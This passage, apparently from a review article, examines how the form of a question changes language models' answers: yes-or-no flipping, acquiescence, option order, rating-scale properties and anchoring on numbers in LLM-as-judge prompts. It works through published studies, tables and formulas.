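A model that neither approves nor opposes an action could reasonably answer "no" to both questions. Huang gives three reasons to doubt this explanation. First, when models described in their own words what they would do, 97.5% of the answers committed to a course of action. Second, GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on nearly as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5 (17 compared with 18), but its figure for the pull of the word was only −0.03. Third, the pull fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no"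 in the same questions. The third reason is the most convincing, because a truly neutral respondent would reject both statements whatever the labels. The first is weaker, since people can choose the lesser evil without approving of it.

### A lean towards affirming

When the order of the options is reversed, the word "yes" still means the affirmative verdict. Huang separated the two by asking for letters instead, for instance "A" for yes and "B" for no. Huang also swapped the letters' meanings, changed the printed order, and alternated the verb between "approve" and "oppose", giving eight prompts. Across the eight, each letter stands for "yes" as often as for "no" and comes first as often as last. Any bias that remains after averaging is towards affirming whatever the question asks.

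GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost free of bias in the ordinary flipped yes-or-no test, with a pull of −0.08. With letters, its pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42. On a dilemma where it had no stance, a pull of that size would mean answering "yes, I approve" 71% of the time and, when the question was flipped, "yes, I oppose" also 71% of the time. If the pulls add up, something in the yes-or-no version must cancel the lean towards affirming, such as an opposite pull towards the word "no". This is inferred from two different sets of prompts, not measured directly.

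Luna leaned towards affirming in all 15 measurements, by between 0.16 and 0.42, across several sets of labels and reasoning settings, so the lean was not specific to the letters A and B. It did depend on the verbs. Huang also rewrote the whole question so that "yes" supported the opposite course, as one might ask "Should the doctor help the patient die?" and then "Should the doctor refuse?" With this wording, the lean shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, with uncertainty intervals that included zero. The figure of +0.42 therefore describes how Luna responds to "approve" and "oppose", and should not be read as a general habit of saying yes.

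### Whether models agree with whatever is asked

Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in people. Braun tested five models for it on nine classification tasks, all of which used legal texts and questions with right answers, such as whether a contract clause is valid. A neutral version asked the model to choose between "valid" and "void". Other versions were yes-or-no questions that asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

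Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish. This conflicts with the idea that models tend to say yes. The published counts for the English tasks resolve much of the conflict:

| Model | Second option, neutral question (%) | "No", plain yes-or-no question (%) | "Yes", "agree" and "disagree" questions combined (%) |
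|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 41 | 63 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20 | 62 | 60 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12 | 29 | 64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 49 |

The first two columns of percentages show the shift that Braun reports. All five models rejected the classification more often when asked "is this clause valid?" than when asked to choose between "valid" and "void". The last column shows the result of a check like Huang's on the same data. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree that this is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this is valid?", so half of all its answers should be "yes". Four of the five models leaned towards "yes", giving it in 60% to 65% of their answers, while GPT-4o gave it in almost exactly half.

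Braun reaches a different conclusion because of the baseline for the "disagree" question. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to that question 1,390 times, and Braun compares this with the 479 times it chose the second option in the neutral version, an increase of 190%. But "no, I don't disagree" means accepting the first option, which the model chose 2,915 times in the neutral version. The model therefore answered "no" less than half as often as it would have if its answers had been consistent.

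In the counts, models accepted the proposed classification less often in every yes-or-no version than in the neutral one. The neutral version may itself be biased, because it always named that classification first. The yes-or-no examples always print "No" last, so the effect of the word can't be separated from the effect of its position.

Other results are also evidence that models don't all lean in the same direction. Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent pattern in an earlier test of acquiescence, though they used phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", which can make a "yes" ambiguous. In Huang's data, Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily towards "no", while GPT-5.4-mini at low reasoning effort leaned towards "yes" by 0.19. Subtracting a standard allowance for acquiescence, as one might for people, would make some models' scores worse.

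### Why undecided questions are the most exposed

Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course was instead of answering yes or no. Subtracting the alternative's rating from that of the course with the better consequences gives a graded stance, $\theta$, on the same axis from −1 to +1. For example, ratings of 3 out of 10 for the course with the better consequences and 7 out of 10 for the alternative give $\theta = 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. The equivalent forms varied the length and direction of the scale and asked whether the course was acceptable, whether it was right or whether one should take it.

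Across these forms, the standard deviation of $\theta$ was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. In Sonnet 4.5's flipped yes-or-no test, by comparison, the two readings each lay an average of 0.91 from their midpoint. The ratings spread the dilemmas over at least two-thirds of the axis in every configuration, so they weren't stable merely because everything scored near the middle. In the median configuration, sampling noise made up only about a tenth of the variation between forms, so repeating one form many times would have left most of that variation in place.

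One difference between models persisted through every change of form and looks like a real difference in stance. On a dilemma that takes place in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99, while the average for the frontier models was −0.67. Gemini rated the action acceptable whichever end of the scale meant "acceptable", and its free-text answers chose the same course.

A yes-or-no question makes form effects larger because it turns a slight leaning into one of two opposite answers. Huang models this with a logistic curve:

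$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

The offset $m$ is how much the form shifts the model's stance. The smaller $s$ is, the more sharply the answers switch from one side to the other as $\theta$ crosses zero.

Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.1. On a dilemma where the model is exactly undecided ($\theta = 0$), $p_+$ is 0.73 and $p_-$ is 0.27, so $b$ is 0.46. On a dilemma where it has a clear stance ($\theta = 0.6$), both shares are above 0.99 and $b$ is less than 0.01. The effect of the question's form is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the shares are so close to 1 that they can hardly change. This fits the finding by Moore and colleagues that models are less consistent on controversial topics.

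It also means that a pull near zero can have different explanations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull, which is good evidence of stability, although the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a modest offset. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the curve fitted to its answers suggests two large offsets, towards "no" and towards the option printed first, that mostly cancel. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that its susceptibility is hard to estimate. Testing a model mainly on questions that are easy for it will therefore make it look more consistent than it is.

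### What reasoning changes

Models do not always reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and Luna in 60.5%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. The "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" conditions in a comparison may therefore be nearly identical.

When models did reason at length, the largest pulls usually shrank. In the ordinary yes-or-no test, the pull moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. For Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the effect of position from −0.13 to −0.02 but didn't detectably change the effect of the word. Huang ran that setting about two weeks after the others, so a change in the hosted model may account for part of the difference. The software that read the answers also missed about a third of them because of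 their formatting, though a more lenient reading gave the same result.

The ordinary flipped test is a poor guide here, as the GPT models' results show. As Luna's reasoning effort rose from none to low to high, its lean towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22, but its score on the flipped test barely changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09). With more reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini's lean rose from 0.01 to 0.19 and then fell to 0.11, so it was smallest without reasoning.

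In another part of the experiment, models stated their decision in their own words instead of using an answer code, which worked better than adding reasoning. Two other language models classified the answers. They agreed on 99.3% of them and never assigned the same answer to opposite courses of action. In the median configuration, the stance read from the free text had a correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings and an equally strong one with $z$. This is some support for $z$ as a measure of stance, but the methods could correlate this well and still differ on a model's overall stance.

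These results come from a small set of familiar dilemmas, which may have appeared in the models' training data. Huang presents them as evidence about question form and makes no claim about how the models would respond to other content. The confidence intervals are also somewhat too narrow. In a simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

### Longer lists of options

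Survey questions often offer four or more answers, so an option's position can have a larger effect. People tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each model answered every version of a question 25 times.

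Reversing the list moved the first answer to the end, where all nine models chose it more often. The increases ranged from 5% to 2,027%, with a median of 82%. The largest increase started from a small base. Each model gave 1,550 answers per version, and an option can become 21 times as common only if the model originally chose it in fewer than 5% of them.

The models also differed in how often reversing the options changed their answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of the questions, Llama-3.3-70B on 50% and Llama-3.2-1B on none. Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust, although the 7-billion-parameter Mistral gave identical distributions on 68%. This is a strict test, because a single different answer out of 25 makes the distributions differ, and sampling noise alone could cause that. The paper is also inconsistent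 about how the options were reversed. It describes the numbers as changing places with the answers, but its worked example keeps "1" attached to "very important", so part of the effect could come from the numbers.

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) proposes that, in questions with right answers, order matters only when a model is uncertain between its top few options and also leans towards certain positions. Huang's curve expresses the same idea for dilemmas, where $m$ represents the lean and a $\theta$ near zero represents the uncertainty.

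Position effects in more recent models can be very small on average. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), models chose among five responses to scenarios of military escalation, listed in random order on every run. If position had no effect, each place in the list would receive 20% of the answers. Claude's shares ranged from 18.8% for the second place to 22.1% for the first, DeepSeek's from 18.2% for the second to 21.5% for the fourth, and ERNIE's from 18.4% for the third to 21.9% for the fifth. With nearly 30,000 answers per model, even these differences are highly statistically significant. But they are averages over all the scenarios, and if most scenarios had a clear favourite, the effect could be much larger in the few that didn't.

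Randomising the order, as that benchmark does, stops a position effect from favouring any particular answer, but it can't give a model a view it doesn't have. A model that always picks the first of four options seems to hold a definite view on every question when the order is fixed. Over all possible orders, it picks each answer 25% of the time. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, reported a similar result for the models of its time, whose answers approached a uniform distribution once the order was balanced.

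*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) scored how closely models' answers matched those of Americans in Pew surveys. Shuffling the options lowered the scores only slightly and left the ranking of the models unchanged. This seems more reassuring, but a model can get a stable score without having a stance. If it spreads its answers evenly, it will resemble whichever group of people is most divided, whatever the order of the options. Current models show more of a stance than that, at least on moral dilemmas, where Huang's balanced measure of stance rises and falls with the graded ratings.

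A questionnaire can also prevent a model from supporting two opposing positions in the same answer. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) does this for 19 disputes that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power. It puts the two positions at opposite ends of one five-point scale, whereas a model that rates each position separately can support both. Each dispute appears in both orders, so a model that answers 2 in one order should answer 4 in the other. If it answers 4 both times, it is leaning towards whichever position comes second.

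Both large and small models were often inconsistent when the order of the positions was reversed. They rarely chose the neutral midpoint, although a model without a stance could have been consistent by choosing it in both orders. When the models did take a stance, they agreed remarkably closely with one another. Nikolaev presented the positions in both orders, so order is unlikely to explain this agreement, but the models could still be responding in the same way to the wording of the positions.

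## The length, direction and labels of the rating scale

When the answers to a question form an ordered scale, a researcher can change much more than their order. Suppose a model reads the statement "Assisted dying should be legal" and answers 4 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table lists six changes to that scale and the answer that would express the same view after each.

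| Property | Change in the prompt | Answer matching the original 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 5 | 7 |
| Midpoint | No "neutral" option, so the scale runs from 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Numeric range | −2 to +2 instead of 1 to 5 | +1 |
| Direction | 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 "strongly disagree" | 2 |
| Endpoint labels | "Disagree" and "agree", without "strongly" | 4 or 5 |
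| Option labels | A to E instead of 1 to 5 | D |

### Number of points

A rating $x$ on a scale from $L$ to $H$ converts to a scale from $L'$ to $H'$ by

$$x' = L' + (x-L)\,\frac{H'-L'}{H-L}$$

Converting ratings between scales is only approximate if the model must answer in whole numbers. On a 1–5 scale, the points are a quarter of the range apart, so a 4 can stand for any position between 62.5% and 87.5% of the way up. On a 1–9 scale, the same range runs from 6 to 8. A 4 on the first scale and a 6 on the second can therefore be consistent.

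Rupprecht and colleagues tested nine models and found that, when the prompt changed, nearly all were less likely to give the same answer on a ten-point scale than on a four-point scale. They recommend shorter scales. But a one-point change covers a third of the range on a four-point scale and only a ninth on a ten-point scale, so answers on the shorter scale may repeat more often but still have larger errors.

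Chance agreement also falls as a scale gets longer. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on moral questions about healthcare and recorded how often each one gave its own most common answer. The median ranged from 68% to 84% on the five-point questions and from 63% to 73% on the seven-point ones. Random answers would match 20% of the time on five points and 14% on seven. Correcting the lowest figures for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, gives (0.68 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.60 and (0.63 − 0.14)/0.86 = 0.57, which are almost equal.

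A difference in points is hard to interpret until it is divided by the scale's range. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) had models judge descriptions of fictional people. On an eleven-point scale of how fair a wage was, Llama-3.1-70B's rating changed by 0.46 points when the worker was a woman instead of a man. On a seven-point scale of how socially close the respondent could be to someone, models rated men up to 0.26 points lower than women. These differences are similar as shares of their scales' ranges, at 4.6% and 4.3%, although the first is almost twice as large in points.

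In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) compared scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points. They turned each answer to 158 survey questions about gender into a statement, and three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters rated how far they agreed with it. For each question, the researchers averaged the ratings, rescaled them to add up to 1 and compared the result with the distribution of Americans' answers. Two-point scales matched the human answers much less closely than the longer scales, which gave similar results to one another.

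Part of that difference comes from the arithmetic. Suppose a question has three possible answers and a model favours the first. On a two-point scale it agrees with the first and disagrees with the other two, which gives the distribution (1, 0, 0). On a four-point scale it might rate them 4, 2 and 2, which gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Human answers are usually spread across the options, so the second distribution looks closer to them even though the model's view is the same. The result is good evidence that a two-point scale loses information, but not that a longer scale makes a model's opinions more like people's.

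### Midpoint

A respondent with no view must take a side if the scale has no midpoint, so some change in the answers is legitimate when a researcher adds or removes one. Rupprecht and colleagues added a midpoint to scales with an even number of options and removed it from scales with an odd number. Llama-3.3-70B's distribution of answers stayed exactly the same on 60% of the questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's on 55% and Llama-3.2-1B's on 3%. When four-point scales gained a midpoint, every model's average moved towards the centre. On scales with eleven options, all the models except the smallest chose the middle option more often than any other.

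Merzlyakova and colleagues report, by contrast, that models make little use of the midpoint. They gave models short stories that leave a question open, such as whether a boy or a girl is bad at maths, and had them rate a statement about each child separately. The researchers treated a central rating as the right answer, but the models often chose extreme ones. Gemma-3-12B leaned strongly towards the gender stereotype in 24% of its answers and strongly the other way in nearly as many, so its average bias was close to zero.

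Careful reading could also produce this pattern of balanced extremes. If a story doesn't say who is bad at maths, a careful reader could strongly disagree with both "The boy is bad at maths" and "The girl is bad at maths". The scoring counts one of those answers as stereotyped and the other as counter-stereotyped. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that strong disagreement may be a way of rejecting an unanswerable statement. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding on values questions, where choosing the midpoint expresses a moderate or undecided view.

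Some models give a neutral answer even when the scale has no midpoint. In the two-point versions of the survey questions, Mistral-7B occasionally answered "3" and explained that there was no difference.

### Numeric range

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the numeric range. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-7B, rated material from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models could give fractional scores on all three, so even the shortest scale allowed fine distinctions. The researchers rescaled the scores to 0–1 and calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between each model's ratings on the three scales. The ICC would be 1 if the range made no difference and there were no sampling noise.

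The average over the six models was 0.96 on MoralChoice, where the judge rates a decision in a moral dilemma, but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where it rates the quality of open-ended answers. Scores on MT-Bench ranged from 0.48 for Mistral-7B to 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B. Mistral-7B was more consistent on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, where it reached 0.92.

Moral decisions have no agreed right answer either, so subjectivity alone can't explain why models were so much more consistent on them. One possible reason is that the ICC depends on how much the items vary, and plainly acceptable decisions may differ more from plainly wrong ones than good answers do from mediocre ones. Sampling noise may also have lowered the MT-Bench figure, since the models ran at a temperature of 1, but the paper doesn't report how well two runs on the same scale agree.

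Lee, Hong and Thorne had already compared models' scores across scales in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, Lee's team used Pearson correlations and reported that a stronger proprietary model is not necessarily more consistent with itself than a smaller open one.

Li and colleagues then tested which scale brought models' ratings closest to people's. Twelve graduate students rated 25 items from each benchmark on all three scales, with a week or more between sessions. The table gives ICCs for how reliably each group rated the items on the 0–5 scale, and for how well the models' average score agreed with the students' average on each scale.

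| Benchmark | Students, 0–5 | Models, 0–5 | Models and students, 0–5 | Models and students, 0–10 | Models and students, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
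| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| All 150 items | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The bottom row shows high agreement even though agreement on summaries and open-ended answers is weak, because pooling counts the large differences between benchmarks as differences between items. Suppose one judge scores two summaries 0.7 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.8 and 0.7. They then rate the toxicity of two mild comments, the first giving 0.1 and 0.2 and the second 0.2 and 0.1. The judges disagree about which summary is better and which comment is more toxic, but the ICC over all four items is 0.96 because both give the summaries high numbers and the comments low ones.

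The figures for models also describe the average of all six, which is more reliable than any single judge. For a panel of $k$ raters with reliability $R_k$, the reliability of one rater is

$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k}$$

For the summaries, this gives 0.573/(6 − 5 × 0.573), or about 0.18. A researcher who uses one model to grade summaries can expect similarly low agreement between its scores and another model's.

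Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale produces the best agreement with people overall, but the models came closest to the students on 0–10 for MT-Bench and on 0–100 for sentence similarity. Among the individual models, Gemini and Mistral also did best on 0–100. Many of the differences are small, the paper gives no confidence intervals, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. When the researchers varied the temperature, Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, which is more than the gap between the best and worst scales in the pooled results.

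The student raters may explain much of the weak result on 0–10. The reliability of the six men's ratings fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while that of the six women's hardly changed (0.933 and 0.932). The models' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, and their agreement with the women fell by 0.026. The scales might have ranked differently with twelve other raters.

### Favourite numbers

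Changing a scale's range can change a model's ratings because models use some numbers far more than others. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters score political texts from 1 to 9. The models scored survey answers about immigration for fear, campaign adverts for negativity, and statements in congressional hearings for grandstanding. The scores clustered on a few values. For example, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the adverts either a 1 or an 8.

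The models also bunched their scores differently. On fear of immigration, the Qwen models' scores clustered towards the low end, while the Llama models' scores had two peaks. Agreement between models was moderate at best, even within one family. No model matched the symmetrical distribution that Licht and colleagues derived from people's comparisons of pairs of texts. That mismatch is weaker evidence than the disagreement between models, because steps on a scale built from comparisons may not correspond to steps on the 1-to-9 scale.

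On a 0–100 scale, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. Licht and colleagues suggest that this comes from training text. In one large training corpus, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". If a model uses only multiples of 10, its ratings on a 0–100 scale are no finer than whole numbers from 0 to 10.

A model's tendency to write certain numbers could also make its scores differ between scales when its judgement hasn't changed. For example, a model might usually give a fairly good text 4 out of 5, 7 out of 10 or 75 out of 100, which convert to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75. These differences would look like an effect of the numeric range, even though they came only from the model's number habits.

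Taking the probability-weighted mean instead of the most likely score can smooth out the bunching, but the scale affects how well this works. Some models write a two-digit number as two tokens, so on a 1–10 scale the probability of "1" as the next token covers both 1 and 10. Licht and colleagues chose a 1–9 scale to avoid this. On that scale, the mean still helped less with Llama-3.3-70B than with Llama-3.1-8B. Both models gave many of the immigration texts a 6, but the larger one put so much probability on its first choice that the mean stayed close to that score.

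### Whether the numbers change the meaning

People can use the numbers on a rating scale to interpret its labels. In *Rating Scales* (1991), Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues asked German respondents how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose one of the equivalent numbers, from −5 to 0. Respondents apparently took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was next to 0, and outright failure when it was next to −5.

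It is not yet clear whether a negative number also changes what a model takes the lowest point of a scale to mean. Li and colleagues compared three ranges that all start at zero, so their results don't test this. The differences they found could equally come from models favouring certain numbers.

A better test would repeat the experiment on models with both ranges, then replace "not at all successful" with an unambiguous label, such as "no successes, but no failures either". If the models had been inferring the meaning of the lowest point from its number, the clearer label should make the two sets of ratings converge. Any remaining difference would suggest that the models have a habit of writing certain numbers.

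### Direction

A researcher can reverse a scale by printing the same options in the opposite order, or by keeping the numbers in place and reversing their meanings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) uses the second method on a seven-point scale. In the ascending version, 1 means strong disagreement and 7 means strong agreement. The descending version reverses these meanings, so a consistent model that answers 6 on the ascending version should answer 2 on the descending one.

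Let $r$ be the rating on the ascending version and $r'$ the rating on the descending one. As with flipped yes-or-no questions, combining the two separates the model's view, $v$, from its pull towards high numbers, $h$:

$$v = \frac{r + (L+H-r')}{2}, \qquad h = \frac{r + r' - (L+H)}{2}$$

If a model answers 6 on a seven-point scale and 4 when the numbering is reversed, its view is (6 + 8 − 4)/2 = 5, or slight agreement, and its bias towards high numbers is (6 + 4 − 8)/2 = 1.

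A model may also answer as if the scale had not been reversed, since high numbers usually mean more of something. It would then give the same number on both versions, such as 6 for a statement it agrees with and 2 for one it disagrees with. The formula would give a neutral view of 4 for both statements, although neither answer was neutral. The mistake can be detected from $h$, which is +2 for the first statement and −2 for the second. A real preference for high numbers would give $h$ the same sign for both.

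Findings on scale direction are mixed. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' answers to an international opinion survey varied greatly when the options ran in descending instead of ascending order. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that direction mattered less than length and usually made no significant difference. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B on two-point scales, where reversing the direction changed the model's distance from the human answers by 0.137 on a measure from 0 to 1.

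However, Merzlyakova and colleagues' method would miss much of the effect. A preference for high numbers raises a model's rating of every answer to a question, and rescaling the ratings to add up to 1 removes part of that increase. Individual ratings could therefore change noticeably while the final comparison with people barely changed. Their result applies more to studies that average over many statements than to the answer to one question.

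### Endpoint labels

Changing the labels at the ends of a scale can change the question. Weeber and colleagues asked how likely a landlord would be to invite an applicant to a viewing, from "unlikely" to "likely". In another task, they asked how likely the respondent would be to hire someone, from "not at all likely to hire" to "certain to hire". If a model puts the chance of either at 80%, it could reasonably choose the top of the first scale but not the top of the second. Changing the labels is a clean test of consistency only if the old and new labels mean the same thing, as "strongly agree" and "agree strongly" do.

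Li and colleagues labelled their rating scales in very different amounts of detail. For sentence similarity and toxicity, they gave only the lowest and highest numbers. For summaries, they added that 0 was "lowest" and 5 "highest", but didn't specify how good a summary had to be to earn a 5. For MT-Bench, they divided the scale into five bands, from "poor" to "excellent".

MT-Bench nevertheless had the lowest agreement across scales, while the two benchmarks without verbal labels had an ICC of about 0.95. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this gap. Still, the result suggests that words such as "good" do little to keep a model's ratings consistent when the quality they describe is vague. The paper prints the bands only for the 0–5 scale, so it is unclear how they were adapted to the other two scales.

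### Letters and numbers attached to the options

Researchers can change the labels on answer options from numbers to letters, or remove them, without changing the options themselves. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared label changes with several other kinds of change in four models. Consistency averaged 0.80 when the labels changed, compared with 0.91 for paraphrases and 0.41 when the options were reordered. With label changes, consistency was slightly lower on subjective questions (0.77) than on questions with right answers (0.83).

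Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, examined labels together with the other properties of a scale. They gave each of 1,235 opinion questions based on American surveys five alternative scales, which varied in wording, number of points and direction. They also used six orders of the options and four ways of labelling them. They tested eight open-weight models from four families, both as base models, which have learned only to continue text, and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests.

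The base models failed this test badly. They favoured the first option, their answers changed with the labels, and they often didn't answer in the required format. Some switched sides on the same question. Rupprecht and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models favoured the last option instead, so a correction that suits one kind of model could increase the bias in the other.

Instruction tuning reduced the variance of the answers by about 50%, which lowers the standard deviation by only about 29%. A typical spread of one point would shrink to 0.7, so Kandlinger and colleagues overstate the improvement when they conclude that instruction tuning enables models to treat equivalent scales as equivalent.

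When the options appeared in random order, removing the labels made the instruction-tuned models more consistent. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to conflicts in symbol binding, the step in which a model links a label to the answer it stands for. With letters, "B" may mean "agree" in one prompt and "strongly disagree" in the next, so a model that tends to choose "B" will appear to give inconsistent answers. Without labels, the model has to write out the answer. This finding concerns shuffled options, and removing numbers may not help on a scale printed in its natural order, where the numbers also show how the answers are ranked.

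## Example scores and other numbers in the prompt

Numbers elsewhere in the prompt can also change a rating. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even one that carries no information. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts their best-known experiment, in which a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 just before people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they saw and adjust too little.

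The anchoring index measures the strength of the pull:

$$A = \frac{\text{estimate after high number} - \text{estimate after low number}}{\text{high number} - \text{low number}}$$

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the numbers did. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36.

Following a number is sometimes a mistake and sometimes a proper use of information, depending on what the number describes:

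- **An irrelevant figure**, such as a price mentioned in passing. Any pull towards it is an error.
- **An earlier score of the same item.** If a competent judge gave it to the same text, it is evidence, and a model may reasonably move towards it. It does harm when the researcher wants an independent second opinion.
- **A scored example**, which is a different item shown with its rating. It can tell the model how to use the scale, so the rating should sometimes change. It does harm if the model copies the number without comparing the two items.

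Suppose one judge gives an essay a 4 and a second judge, working independently, would give it an 8. The average is 6. If the second judge sees the 4 and compromises on 6, that is a reasonable answer, but a researcher who then averages the two scores gets 5, because the first judge's opinion has counted twice.

### Irrelevant numbers

For *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate 100 questions, edited them by hand and put them to 11 models, none newer than early 2025. For 60 questions, they first asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, then asked for its estimate. For the other 40, they included an unrelated statement in the prompt, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114."

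The researchers counted a higher-or-lower question as anchored if the answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4, the lower end of the usual range for people. They counted a question with an unrelated number as anchored if the answers changed significantly and by more than 20% on average. Overall, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B with reasoning to 61% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Unrelated numbers alone affected 5% of questions for Qwen3-235B, 13% for GPT-4o and more than 60% for the two smallest models.

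The figures for unrelated numbers are the better evidence of error, because the numbers in the higher-or-lower questions lay between half and twice the true value, and a model that hadn't learned the answer could reasonably use them as hints. Both measures also ignore direction, so an answer that moved away from the number could count as anchored.

Huang and colleagues traced how anchoring arises inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran a prompt normally and saved the model's internal activations, then ran it again with noise added to the key words. They then restored the saved activation for one word in one layer and measured how far the output returned to normal. Restoring the number or the words "higher" and "lower" had an effect mainly in the first half of the model's 32 layers. They conclude that anchoring is shallow and comes from early word associations that later reasoning can dilute. But they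 traced only ten questions, all chosen because the model had been anchored on them. They did not compare these with questions where the model ignored the number, so the pattern may only show how the model reads any number.

The remedies tested on two small models were unreliable. The most successful was an instruction to set their own criteria before accepting any reference value. It cut the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B the share stayed at about 40%, because fewer higher-or-lower questions were anchored but more questions with unrelated numbers were. Telling the models to think carefully, or to reconsider their first answer, made both models slightly worse overall.

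More recent models seem to resist irrelevant numbers better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) presented the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. The high number was the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and the low number was the true answer divided by 1.5, a ratio of 2.25. When the numbers were presented as random, Qwen3-8B's estimates after the high number were typically 2.15 times its estimates after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also showed only small average effects, but a preliminary check suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers.

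All the questions in Jhang's anchoring test had factual answers. The 2025 study mixed factual questions with ones that asked for a judgement, such as how much one would pay for a cinema ticket, but it doesn't report the two kinds separately. Neither study therefore shows how much a number in the prompt shifts an opinion. When a question asks for an opinion, a model can't resist an anchor by knowing the answer. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist anchors when they are confident but wrong, and remain susceptible when they are accurate but unsure. If this also holds for opinions, irrelevant numbers should influence a model most when it is nearly undecided.

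### Earlier scores of the same item

When an LLM judge grades a revised text, the score of an earlier version may still be in its prompt. In August 2026, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect on eight models, which scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts covered summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. There were three conditions:

- **No history:** the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
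- **Revision:** the prompt also said that the text was a revision.
- **Earlier score:** the prompt also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score, drawn at random from 0 to 3.99.

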